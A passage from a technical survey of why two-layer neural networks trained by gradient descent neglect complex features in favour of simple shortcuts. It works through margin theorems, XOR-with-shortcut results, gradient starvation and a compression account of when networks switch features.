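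The growth rates of the units suggest why. Late in training, when example i has loss factor p_i, a unit with direction u grows at a rate proportional to u · Σ p_i y_i x_i, where the sum is over the examples that activate the unit. If some direction would improve the margin, units near it grow faster than the rest, and an infinitely wide network always has such units. Even if these units start out tiny, they can catch up because training time is unlimited.

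Chizat and Bach leave open whether training converges, and they give no bound on how long it takes. Their main proof needs an activation smoother than the ReLU, such as its square, and they treat the ReLU in a separate theorem. Ji and Telgarsky proved a version for finite networks with squared ReLUs. In their version, the margin is within 4ε of the best if, at some time during training, the units are within ε of their final directions and every point on the sphere has a unit within ε of it. The number of units needed to cover a sphere this finely grows exponentially with the dimension.

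Morwani and colleagues used the infinite-width result to prove neglect for a broad class of data. Their Theorem 4.1 has these conditions:

- The coordinates are independent of one another once the label is known.
- The linear coordinate x₁ is at least γ on positive examples and at most −γ on negative ones, both limits occur in the data, and γ ≥ 1.
- On every other coordinate, the values of the positives include 1 and −1 and those of the negatives include 0. At least one of these coordinates determines the label by itself.
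- The data have bounded values and a bounded density.
- The network is infinitely wide, has biases, starts in the rich regime, and trains both layers by gradient flow on the logistic loss over the whole distribution.
- Training converges, and some further technical conditions hold.

The theorem then states that all hidden units end up in two groups of equal total size. One group has positive output weights and input weights along x₁, and the other has negative output weights and input weights in the opposite direction. Up to a constant factor, the network computes

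f(x) = ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁).

This function depends only on x₁. It is nearly linear, but twice as steep for x₁ between −1/γ and 1/γ, where there are no data.

The proof uses a weighted average of the scores y f(x) to compare this network with every competitor. The lowest score in the data can't exceed any weighted average of the scores, and the average for a whole network can't exceed what the best single unit would achieve if it had the network's entire size. Morwani and colleagues choose the weighting that makes this bound as tight as possible. Half of the weight goes to the negative example with x₁ = −γ and zeros elsewhere. The other half is split equally among the 2^(d−1) positive examples with x₁ = γ and every combination of 1 and −1 elsewhere. (The paper swaps the two weights by mistake.) This step requires independence, which guarantees that all these combinations occur.

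Under this weighting, the contribution of a positive unit's slab weights to w · x is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it cancels unless it sometimes closes the gate. Closing the gate on the unfavourable combinations helps somewhat, but larger slab weights leave less of the unit's limited length for x₁ and the bias. Morwani and colleagues bound the benefit and find that it is always smaller than the loss. The best unit therefore has no slab weights, and only a network made up of the two groups in the theorem reaches the bound.

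When γ ≥ 1, the ReLU units in each group output zero on examples from the other class. On a negative example at x₁ = −γ, a positive unit's input, including its bias, is proportional to 1 − γ², which is above zero when γ < 1. This condition is unrelated to the threshold of 1/√3 in the bias-free example.

LSN data almost satisfy these conditions. The Gaussian coordinates qualify because they take values near 0, 1 and −1 in both classes, and the theorem does not require every extra coordinate to be informative. Only the technical conditions fail, because Gaussian values are unbounded and the first two coordinates take isolated values. The theorem applies after truncating the noise and slightly blurring the first two coordinates, while keeping |x₁| at 1 or more.

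Unlike the result of Shah and colleagues, this result applies when both layers are trained, covers the logistic loss, and describes the end of training instead of a few early steps. But it requires infinite width and assumes convergence, which is what one would most like to see proved.

### When the linear coordinate is small

Shah and colleagues also say that their result holds when the linear coordinate separates the classes by much less than the slab does. Below γ = 1/√3, the network that ignores the slab no longer has the largest parameter-norm margin, so one might expect longer training to move away from it. The calculations in this section do not come from the papers, except where one is named.

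Suppose every positive unit is active on both clusters, which means |w₂| < γw₁, and let S be the sum of v_j w_2j over these units. The score is then a common value plus S on the cluster (γ, 1), and the same value minus S on (γ, −1). If S is positive, (γ, 1) has the higher score and hence the smaller loss factor, so (γ, −1) contributes more to the gradient and every positive unit's slab weight falls. If S is negative, the slab weights rise. Once S is zero, the two clusters' effects on the slab weights cancel and these weights stop changing. The linear weights keep growing, so each unit turns further towards (1, 0).

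If one follows only the combined linear weight w and the combined slab weight w̄, this is logistic regression with the loss

log(1 + e^(−γw − w̄)) + log(1 + e^(−γw + w̄)).

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) analyses this function. The gradient with respect to w̄ always has the same sign as w̄, so each step moves w̄ towards zero. With a large step size, w̄ can overshoot zero, but it stays bounded even while the loss oscillates. The network that ignores the feature is therefore stable, even though a better one exists. To reach the better one, some units would have to become inactive on one cluster, and gradient descent does not move them in that direction.

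The exception is a small positive unit that never joined the others and is still aimed at (γ, 1) alone. In the late phase, its size grows like the total size of the linear units raised to the power √(1 + γ²)/(2γ). When γ is above 1/√3, this power is less than 1 and the unit's share shrinks toward zero. When γ is below 1/√3, the unit's share grows, but slowly, because the total size of the linear units grows only like log t. At γ = 0.5 the power is about 1.12, and log t must grow about 300-million-fold for the share to grow tenfold. At γ = 0.1 the power is about 5, and the share grows tenfold as t rises from a million to about 40 billion. An infinitely wide network always has such units, so the stability of the neglecting network is consistent with Chizat and Bach's theorem.

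How many such units remain depends on early training. On LSN data, the slab weight grows until the gates sort by class. Replacing x₁ by γy slows the sorting, so the slab weight has longer to grow. For gradient flow with unlimited data, the slab weight of a positive unit grows by a factor of e^(1/(2γ²)) with this change, rather than e^(1/2), as long as it stays small compared with the noise weights. The factor is about 7 at γ = 0.5 and about 3,000 at γ = 0.25. At d = 10,000, a typical slab weight starts at a hundredth of the length of the noise weight vector. It stays small at γ = 0.5, and the unit joins the others, but at γ = 0.25 it would overtake the noise weights before the gates sort, and some units would settle on single clusters.

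The network should therefore keep ignoring the feature for γ down to roughly 1/√(log d), which is about 0.33 at d = 10,000. Shah and colleagues' statement holds for any fixed γ once d is large enough, but realistic values of d limit what "much less" can mean. For γ between 0.33 and 0.58, gradient flow reaches a network with a suboptimal parameter-norm margin and stays there.

### Proofs that follow training to the end

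*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves one theorem in which small initial weights lead to the largest margin and another in which they do not. The networks use the leaky ReLU with slope α and have no biases, and both layers are trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss.

For the favourable case, they assume that the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x is in the training set, −x is too, with the opposite label. One can then replace any hidden unit with two half-sized units with opposite weights without lowering the margin. Such a pair computes a linear function, because leaky ReLUs satisfy φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. They deduce that every network with the largest parameter-norm margin is linear and represents the hard-margin support vector machine.

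They also show that training reaches the solution with the largest margin. Let μ be the average of y x over the training set. While the weights are tiny, symmetry makes the function G from the theory of early alignment linear, so every unit turns towards μ or −μ. The network then behaves like one with only two units, which converge to the largest-margin solution. If the initial scale is below some threshold and two technical conditions hold, this happens in a network of m ≥ 2 units with probability 1 − 2^−(m−1), the chance that at least one unit turns towards each direction. The hardest step is to show that endless training doesn't undo the alignment. They prove that once the weights are large and their direction is close enough to a local maximum of the margin, gradient flow keeps it close forever.

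This theorem is less informative about neglected features than it seems, because its symmetry assumption rules out the slab feature that LSN networks ignore. Symmetry requires the negatives' values of x₂ to be the mirror image of the positives' values. A three-point slab has positives at 1 and −1, so the negatives would also have to be at −1 and 1, and x₂ alone would give no information about the label.

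Without symmetry the favourable result breaks down easily. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable data set, let w* be the unit vector of its hard-margin support vector machine and w⊥ a unit vector perpendicular to it, and add just three positive examples:

Hw*, εw* + Kw⊥ and εw* − Kw⊥,

with H and K large and ε small. With probability 1 − 2^−m, gradient flow from small enough initial weights then converges to a network that behaves like a single leaky ReLU, ½φ(w* · x). Its decision boundary is linear, and its parameter-norm margin is provably not the largest.

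The last two added points have the same shape as the clusters (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), with γ = ε/K. A network could classify them with a larger margin by giving each its own unit. But the first added point lies far out along w* and dominates the average that determines early alignment. Every surviving unit therefore turns towards w* and responds positively to both of the last two points. The pushes from these two points perpendicular to w* then balance, as in the stability calculation above, and the units do not separate again even with infinite training time.

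## What if the simple feature is only partly reliable?

On LSN data the linear coordinate always predicts the label, so a network that uses it alone can reach zero hinge loss. Suppose instead that a simple coordinate, which we call the shortcut, agrees with the label on only a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. A network that outputs s or −s according to the shortcut misclassifies the remaining fraction λ. These examples keep producing gradient throughout training unless the network fits them some other way.

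That gradient need not teach the network anything new. Under the logistic loss, the best value of s is

s = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where the network gives its own prediction a probability of exactly 1 − λ. For λ = 0.1, s is about 2.2. The loss factor is then 0.9 on each exception and 0.1 on every other example, so an exception pushes nine times as hard. But there are nine times as many other examples, and they push the shortcut weight the opposite way, so the total is zero. The network learns a second feature only if the examples also push some other weight in a consistent direction.

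Suppose the sign of x₁ is flipped on a fraction λ of the examples in LSN data, and the gates are sorted by the sign of x₁. With unlimited data, the slab weight does not change, even though the loss is well above zero. The flipped positive examples have x₁ = −1, so they open the gates of the units with negative output weights. Half of these examples have slab value 1 and half have −1, so their pushes on the slab weight cancel, as they do for ordinary positive examples.

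### A shortcut beside an XOR pattern

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved a theorem about a partly reliable shortcut and a different complex pattern. Their inputs have d coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label, y = −x₁x₂, is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates. It is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree, and neither coordinate alone is correlated with it. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals y with probability 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and ½. The other d − 3 coordinates are random noise. Examples with x₃ = y form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

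The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, and its output is the average of v_j · ReLU(w_j · x) over the units. Each input weight vector starts in a random direction with length θ, and each output weight starts at θ or −θ. Mini-batch gradient descent trains both layers on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step.

The theorem assumes, for a large enough constant C, that

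- the step size η is well below 1/log³ d, but not smaller than about d^(−C),
- the number of units is well above log⁵ d and well below d^C,
- the initial scale θ is well below 1/(log d)^(5C), but not smaller than about d^(−C/2),
- the batch size is well above d log⁶ d/θ²,
- λ is well below 1/log d.

"Well below" means the ratio of the two quantities goes to zero as d grows. Then, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network's accuracy after T steps is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. T is of order (log d)/η if θ shrinks like a power of d, and of order (log d)/(η log log d) if θ shrinks like a power of log d.

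As d grows, the network therefore gets nearly every exception wrong, which is far worse than guessing. Yet without the shortcut, about the same number of steps, up to a factor of log log d, is enough to learn XOR.

The condition on λ is hard to apply at a particular dimension. At d = 10,000, 1/log d is about 0.11, and the theorem does not show whether λ = 0.01 is far enough below that. The theorem describes shortcuts that become perfectly reliable as d goes to infinity.

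### How the shortcut takes over

Training begins with a short period of sign alignment. While all outputs are near zero, a typical gate is open on about half of the examples, and y x₃ averages 1 − 2λ. Each step therefore moves the shortcut weight w₃ by about ηv(½ − λ), in the direction of the unit's output weight v. Some shortcut weights start with the opposite sign to v, but they cross zero quickly because their initial size is only about θ/√d, compared with θ for v. In a simulation by LaBonte and Muthukumar with d = 100, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a typical misaligned weight needs about five steps. The theorem gives a time of order √(log d)/(η√d) for all units to align.

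Because v and w₃ grow together and soon have nearly the same size, each step then multiplies both by about 1 + η(½ − λ), so they grow exponentially. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, the output weights are fixed, so the linear weight grows by the same amount at every step. Here, after on the order of (log log d)/η steps, the shortcut weight has grown from about θ/√d to θ times a power of log d, while the XOR weights are still of order θ/√d, up to powers of log d. The output now has the same sign as x₃ for almost every input.

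So far nothing has actively held the XOR weights back, and the argument works for constant λ as well. Suppression comes in the last and longest part of training. By then y f(x) is close to some value γ on nearly all of the majority group and close to −γ on nearly all of the minority group. Writing ψ(γ) for 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), the shortcut weight gains approximately

ηw₃(1 − λ − ψ(γ))

per step. This begins as exponential growth and slows down as γ rises.

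The XOR weights grow slowly during this time for two reasons. The loss factor on the majority group falls like e^(−γ), and the shortcut usually determines whether a ReLU gate is open, so x₁ and x₂ rarely do. Minority examples still have loss factors near 1, but they are too rare to contribute much to the gradient.

The condition on λ comes from this last phase. The proof covers training until γ is about log log d, at which point 1 − ψ(γ) is about 1/log d. The shortcut weight keeps growing until then only if λ is smaller than about 1/log d.

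### When exceptions stay common

If λ is constant, γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ) and the shortcut weight stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated what happens next, using 100 dimensions, a step size of 0.05, an initial scale of 0.01 and batches of 5,000. When λ was large enough, the shortcut weights rose exponentially and then fell exponentially. As they fell, at around step 500, several of the ten hidden units learned the XOR pattern.

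The network kept the shortcut when it learned XOR. Some units had large XOR weights and small shortcut weights, and the rest had the reverse. More units learned XOR when λ was larger. In networks with 50 units, the average of y f(x) on the minority group was very negative for small λ. For larger λ, it eventually became positive, and the networks classified both the majority and minority groups perfectly.

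LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a calculation for a single idealised unit. Let s be the size of its shortcut weight and r the size of its XOR weights, and assume that its output weight also has size s. Time is τ = ηt, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. As long as r is much smaller than s, the model is

ds/dτ = s(1 − λ − ψ(s²)),

dr/dτ = s²[(1 − λ)ψ(−s²) + λψ(s²)] r.

The shortcut weight settles where s² = Γ, with Γ = log((1 − λ)/λ). At that point the square bracket equals 2λ(1 − λ), so r grows exponentially at the rate

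R = 2λ(1 − λ)Γ.

It catches up with s after a time

τ_c = log(√Γ/r₀)/R,

where r₀ is its starting size.

Take λ = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.001, the typical size of a weight component at the start of the simulations. Then Γ = log 9 ≈ 2.197, so s is about 1.48 and R = 0.18 × 2.197 ≈ 0.3955. The crossing time is log(1,482)/0.3955, or about 18.5, which is about 370 steps at a step size of 0.05. Starting from 0.01 and growing at the rate ½ − λ = 0.4, the shortcut takes about 12.5 units of time to reach its equilibrium, or another 250 steps. The total of about 620 steps is of the same order as the 500 steps in the simulations.

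| λ | Γ | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ_c | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 15.9 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18.5 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 | 11,400 |

The crossing time is finite for every λ between 0 and ½, so in the idealised model even a shortcut that fails once in a thousand examples only delays the learning of XOR. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to the network at step T and not to later steps.

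The calculation does not prove that a real network learns XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for constant λ preliminary and leave the full analysis open. The model follows one unit, but units in the simulations behave differently from one another. The model also fails as λ approaches ½. Its growth rate R falls from 0.44 at λ = 0.2 to 0.19 at λ = 0.4 and to zero at λ = ½, where x₃ is pure noise and XOR should be easiest to learn. This error occurs because the model sets the output weight equal to the shortcut weight, so both go to zero together.

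A more serious weakness of the idealised model is the growth rate it assumes for the XOR weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove an upper bound on this rate, and the model treats a version of that bound as an equality, so the real rate could be much lower. If the shortcut sorts the gates perfectly, a unit with a positive output weight is open equally often on the majority examples with (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1) and on those with (−1, 1). The effects of these two groups on the XOR weights cancel, as they do on the slab weight, so the XOR weights can grow only when some gates are not sorted. In the simulations, the fall of the shortcut weights may produce such gates, but the idealised model does not include gates.

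### A noisy coordinate beside perfect ones

Shah and colleagues tested a partly reliable simple feature using data with 50 coordinates. The simple feature is one coordinate, a noisy linear block with p = 0.1, which allows at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 coordinates are 7-slabs, which are more complex, but any one of them determines the label completely. The researchers trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units on 40,000 examples.

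The networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% test accuracy. When Shah and colleagues randomised the noisy linear coordinate, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks gained nothing from the 49 slab coordinates, which could have removed the remaining errors. After the researchers deleted the noisy coordinate, the same kinds of network reached about 100% on the slabs alone.

Poor training settings are an unlikely explanation. For each network, Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay, with up to 10 million updates each, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The 180 included the combination that had worked for the slabs alone. They note that some other variant of gradient descent might still succeed.

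The networks memorised most of the exceptions in the training set. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples lie in the uninformative band of the linear coordinate, and the best threshold gets half of them wrong. A network that used only this threshold would therefore make about 2,000 training errors. The actual networks had training accuracies of 98.4% to 99.9%, or 640 to 40 errors. Since the rest of the input consists of slabs, they almost certainly used the slab values to pick out individual examples, without finding the rule that links those values to the label.

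Memorisation removes the gradient that might otherwise have led the network to learn the slabs, and training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01. Networks in LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting cannot memorise examples, because every batch is new. But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues' networks did not memorise the exceptions when trained with stronger weight decay, and they still had 95% accuracy on both training and test data after 10 million updates.

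The symmetry of the slabs probably contributes. Like a 3-slab, a 7-slab averages zero within each class, so its first-order pushes cancel on the exceptions as well as on the other examples.

### Gradient starvation as a general account

The falling loss factor in the XOR proof is an example of gradient starvation, a term Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined for cases where learning a common feature leaves little gradient for learning a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* formally defines the idea in a way that is not specific to one data set.

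The definition of starvation applies to very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the output is a linear function of the weights. Each training example then has a fixed vector of derivatives, one for each weight. Multiplying each vector by its example's label and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, which the paper calls features, and the amount of each feature in each example. The singular value s_j is the strength of feature j. The network's response to feature j, z_j, is the sum over the examples of the label times the output, y f(x), weighted by the amount of feature j in each example. Feature i starves feature j if increasing s_i² lowers z_j at the end of training.

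The central theorem concerns two features that overlap slightly in the examples. If feature 1 is stronger and training minimises the logistic loss with weight decay, feature 1 starves feature 2.

Two examples are enough to show the effect. Example 1 contains 0.95 of feature 1 and −0.3 of feature 2, and example 2 contains 0.3 of feature 1 and 0.95 of feature 2. In example 2, y f(x) is therefore 0.3z₁ + 0.95z₂. When both features have a squared strength of 10 times the weight decay coefficient, z₂ ≈ 1.07 at the optimum. Raising the squared strength of feature 1 a hundredfold reduces z₂ to about 0.32. Feature 1 now supplies most of the score on example 2, so the example's loss factor drops from 0.16 to 0.03 and little gradient is left for feature 2.

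Suppose feature 1 is misleading in example 2, so that its amount there is −0.3 instead of 0.3 (and the −0.3 in example 1 becomes 0.3). In this setting, that single exception is enough to prevent starvation. The same hundredfold increase raises z₂ slightly, from 2.05 to 2.11, because a stronger feature 1 makes example 2 harder to classify and the network needs more of feature 2 to compensate.

Ordinary networks are very different from this model, since the theorem assumes infinite width, two classes, two features with a small overlap, and an approximation to the training dynamics. In the lazy regime, a starved feature has a smaller response but remains available because features stay fixed during training. In the rich regime, hidden units must turn towards a feature before the network can use it, and examples where the simple feature fails do not help if their gradient contributions to those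 units cancel.

An experiment in the same paper does show a network with one hidden layer learning a second feature when the first fails on a few points. The researchers trained 500 ReLU units on two classes of points in the plane. The horizontal coordinate could classify all but a few of the points, and no straight line separated the classes. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network separated them using the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, dropout and weight decay did not restore the curved boundary.

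The paper's test on coloured digits is less informative about neglect, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so preferring it was not a mistake on that data. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour agreed with the label on 90% of the examples in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, while shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. A network trained in the usual way scored 23.7% on test images in which colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The same kind of network scored 9.4% on images with colour and no digits, so it had not ignored shape completely.

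### Delay or neglect?

Networks often learn complex features after simple ones. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared deep networks during training with simpler classifiers, using a measure of how much of one classifier's performance another explains. Early in training, a linear classifier explained almost all of the networks' improvement. The networks later learned more complex functions but retained the linear one, even after the training error had reached zero. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with constant λ, the network likewise learns XOR late and keeps the shortcut.

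Shah and colleagues found what looks like the opposite because they used different data. A linear classifier usually makes many errors on real data, so the network can reduce its loss by learning something more. On their LSN data, a linear classifier makes no errors, and training with the hinge loss stops as soon as the linear coordinate is enough.

The network needs errors to move on from the simple feature, but errors are not always enough. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found cases where they were enough and cases where they were not. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was the parity of their sum, and the shortcut was the parity of the largest number. Chou and Hoang trained 30 networks of each kind on 16,384 examples for 15,000 passes. They counted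 how many networks, at some point, correctly classified every example in a separate set on which the shortcut was always wrong.

| Shortcut agrees with label | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The one-layer networks kept relying on the shortcut because the exceptions' gradients, though large throughout training, were balanced by those of the other examples. When a shortcut is right 90% of the time, balance requires an exception's gradient to be 9 times as large as that of an example the shortcut gets right. Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 8.8 at the end of training. When the shortcut is right 70% of the time, balance requires a ratio of 2.3, and they measured 2.4. The two groups' gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

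A more reliable shortcut made two-layer networks more likely to learn the true rule. Chou and Hoang attribute this to the network soon fitting the ordinary examples, whose gradients then fade until those of the exceptions dominate. They note that their evidence for this is correlational. The amplified gradient cannot be enough on its own, since the one-layer networks had it too.

In the XOR model, by contrast, a more reliable shortcut slows learning of the true rule. The effects may differ because a network can learn XOR when x₃ carries no information, whereas the transformers with two layers and two heads never learned the parity of the sum when the shortcut carried none. Learning the shortcut may have given these transformers something they could use to learn the full rule.

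A network can also lose a feature it has learned. When Chou and Hoang raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 networks with two layers and two heads still reached perfect accuracy at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

No finite experiment can prove that a network would never learn a feature, but one can identify what is slowing or preventing learning. If the feature's weights are growing slowly, as in the idealised XOR model, longer training will help. It is unlikely to help if the loss has reached zero, the network has memorised the exceptions or the opposing pushes cancel.

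### How the amount of data changes the choice

More data makes exceptions harder to memorise and increases the benefit of a rule that covers them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) turns this into a quantitative prediction. It treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of the L bits needed to specify a predictor and the bits needed to correct its errors. If the predictor leaves h bits of uncertainty per label, the total for N examples is L + Nh bits.

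A complex predictor has a larger L and a smaller h than a shortcut. It becomes the better choice once

N > (L_complex − L_shortcut)/(h_shortcut − h_complex).

Suppose the complex predictor is perfect but takes 1,000 more bits to specify than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per label, so the complex predictor gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, corrections take 0.08 bits per label, and the number of examples rises to about 12,400. On LSN data the shortcut is perfect and needs no corrections, so the complex predictor's description is longer however many examples there are.

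Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on images of digits with a colour and a small pixel pattern at the edge, varying how reliable and how complex the features were. They trained networks on data sets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched from colour to shape with less data, as the formula predicts. However, they switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden jump.

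The agreement is less surprising given how they measured L. They trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the excess error the networks made before learning it. A feature is "simple" in this sense if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. The result therefore shows that learning speed on separate features predicts which one a network will use, but it does not explain why some features are quicker to learn.

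The formula may also explain Shah and colleagues' noisy-linear result. A tenth of the 40,000 examples fall in the uninformative band, and each adds one bit, for a total of about 4,000 bits. If learning the slabs takes more bits than that, the data set is too small to justify the switch, and a larger one might reverse the result.

More training data can lead networks to rely on a feature one would not want them to use. In some of Marty and colleagues' experiments, the pixel pattern was a very good predictor in training but depended on which source the images came from. Networks trained on intermediate amounts of data relied on digit shape, but those trained on more data relied on the pixel pattern instead.

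The formula doesn't include training time, which matters when the number of steps is limited. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on the parity of a hidden subset of bits, a task that gets harder as the string of bits gets longer. Fully connected networks with three layers improved steadily with more data. Transformers limited to 10,000 updates sometimes did worse with more distinct examples. Their accuracy on the training data was low too, so they had run out of steps before they learned the rule. When Paren increased the number of updates in proportion to the data, the effect weakened but did not disappear. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks and used different training settings, so architecture alone may not explain the contrast.

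## When does gradient descent learn several directions instead of one?

On LSN data, the hidden units of a trained network point in opposite directions along the linear coordinate, depending on the sign of their output weight. The slab weights stay small because their gradient contributions cancel within each class, the linear coordinate soon makes each hidden unit active on only one class, and the hinge loss then reaches zero. Other kinds of data lack at least one of these conditions, and on several of them the same kind of network provably learns more directions.

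### XOR without a shortcut

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied the XOR task that LaBonte and Muthukumar later combined with a shortcut. The label is again y = −x₁x₂, but here all d coordinates are independent. Glasgow used the same kind of network, training and starting weights as LaBonte and Muthukumar. She doubled the logistic loss so that its gradient at zero output equals the hinge gradient, and the initial scale shrinks like a power of 1/log d.

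The theorem requires fresh batches of at least d·polylog(d) examples, where polylog(d) means some power of log d. With high probability, the average loss then gets close to zero at some point within on the order of (log d)/η steps. With suitable settings, training uses about d·polylog(d) examples in total, while a lazy network needs on the order of d² for the same task.

The trained network has four main directions. In the first two coordinates, units with positive output weights point along (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and units with negative output weights point along (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

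We can see how the units find these directions by splitting each input into its first two coordinates z and its noise coordinates ξ. The inputs z + ξ and −z + ξ have the same label. If the noise contributes more to w · x than z does, the gate is open on both inputs or closed on both, and their pushes on the first two weights cancel. Only pairs in which z contributes more affect these weights, and they make up about 0.8|w · z|/‖w‖ of all pairs. The push is therefore proportional to the weights themselves, like the push on the slab weight. When |v| = ‖w‖, the part of w along the unit's useful diagonal grows exponentially at a rate of about 0.4, and the part along the other diagonal shrinks at the same rate. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

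On LSN data under gradient flow, the slab weight of a positive unit grows by a factor of only 1.65 before the linear coordinate makes the gates match the labels. On XOR data no coordinate can do this, so the growth continues. The useful part of w starts at about 1/√d of w's length and takes about log(√d)/0.4 units of time to grow as large as the noise weights. At d = 10,000 this is about 11.5, or 230 steps at η = 0.05. The estimate is rough because the growth rate changes once the useful part is no longer small.

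Deleting the linear coordinate from LSN data has a similar effect. The ratio a in the gradient formulas then stays at zero, and the slab weight of a positive unit grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2 when |v| = ‖w‖. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that their networks learned the complex coordinates once the simplest one was removed.

Saturation also works differently on XOR data. A unit along (1, −1) outputs zero on almost all examples at (−1, 1), so fitting one of the four clusters does little to reduce the loss on the others. The cluster with the lowest score has the largest loss factor, so its units grow fastest, which evens out the four scores. On LSN data, by contrast, learning the linear coordinate lowers the loss on every example.

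Glasgow's proof depends on training both layers. It requires only a tenth of the units to learn a useful direction for each cluster. The weights of these units then grow in both layers, and growth in each layer speeds up growth in the other, so these units outgrow the rest. If the output weights were fixed, units without a useful direction could grow at a comparable rate, and the proof would no longer control them. The second half of the proof also requires inputs of ±1 and has no known extension to Gaussian inputs.

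### Prominent directions on general data

One can calculate the useful directions for XOR by hand. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves a theorem for almost any training set, including those that no linear classifier can separate. The theorem assumes gradient flow on the logistic loss, both layers trained from small balanced weights, a very slightly smoothed ReLU and, for technical reasons, an odd input dimension.

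The theorem uses the function G from the theory of early alignment, where G(u) is the average of y ReLU(u · x). A unit that has settled at an extremum of G grows exponentially at a rate proportional to |G| at that point. The units that grow fastest are therefore at the directions where |G| is largest over the whole sphere, and Tsoy and Konstantinov call these units prominent. As the initial scale goes to zero, all other units become negligible in comparison. The number of prominent directions depends on the data, not the width, and a sufficiently wide network finds all of them with high probability. The prominent units stay close to their directions until the weights reach a small fixed size, provided no training example is perpendicular to any of these directions.

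At a realistic initial scale, the other units can still matter. If |G| at some direction is 90% of its maximum, units at that direction grow about 250,000-fold in the time the prominent units grow a millionfold. The slower units are then a quarter as large as the prominent ones and contribute about a sixteenth as much to the output. If |G| is half its maximum, they are a thousandth as large and contribute a millionth as much.

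The theorem doesn't state the directions explicitly, and there is no general formula for how many there are. Finding them requires maximising |G| for the data at hand. Several directions can be prominent only if they tie exactly for the largest |G|. On LSN data with equally common classes, G is ½ along the linear coordinate and −½ in the opposite direction, so two directions are prominent. If 60% of the examples were positive, the values would be 0.6 and −0.4, and only one direction would be prominent. A network needs units with negative output weights to produce a negative score, so in that case these units would have to grow after the stage that the theorem covers. There can therefore be fewer prominent directions than directions in the fully trained network.

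Tsoy and Konstantinov do identify the directions for one family of data that resembles XOR. In the first two coordinates, the positive examples form tight clusters around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1). The data are also symmetric under swapping or reflecting these coordinates. |G| then has exactly four maxima, at the four cluster directions. A network with k hidden units learns all four with probability about 1 − 4(3/4)^k, which is about 99% for k = 20.

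Each of the two coordinates averages zero within both classes, as the slab coordinate does, but these clusters are so tight that noise rarely determines whether a gate is open. A typical unit is open on one positive cluster and closed on the opposite one, so the two clusters' gradient contributions to it do not cancel. The data also has no linear coordinate that would make gates open for one label and closed for the other.

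Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that when a network has just four units, one near each cluster direction, training ends with the units exactly along those directions and equal in size. Under this assumption, they prove that larger networks end training in the same four directions. To support the assumption, they show that the balanced four-unit network is a local maximum of the parameter-norm margin, and the four-unit networks in their simulations approach this balanced state. They also trained a network with 4,096 units, and almost all of its units ended up in four directions. The same happened when the angle between the cluster directions was 60° instead of 90°.

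### One direction per class

A data set is orthogonally separable if the inner products between examples are positive within each class and zero or negative between classes. In *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, Phuong and Lampert (2021) proved that a network learns one direction for each class on such data when both layers are trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss from small balanced weights. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2^−k for k hidden units and requires the examples closest to the boundary in each class to span the whole input space.

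Let w₊ be the shortest vector with w₊ · x ≥ 1 on every positive example, and w₋ the shortest with w₋ · x ≥ 1 on every negative example. Up to scale, the network converges to

a·ReLU(w₊ · x) − b·ReLU(w₋ · x), with a, b ≥ 0.

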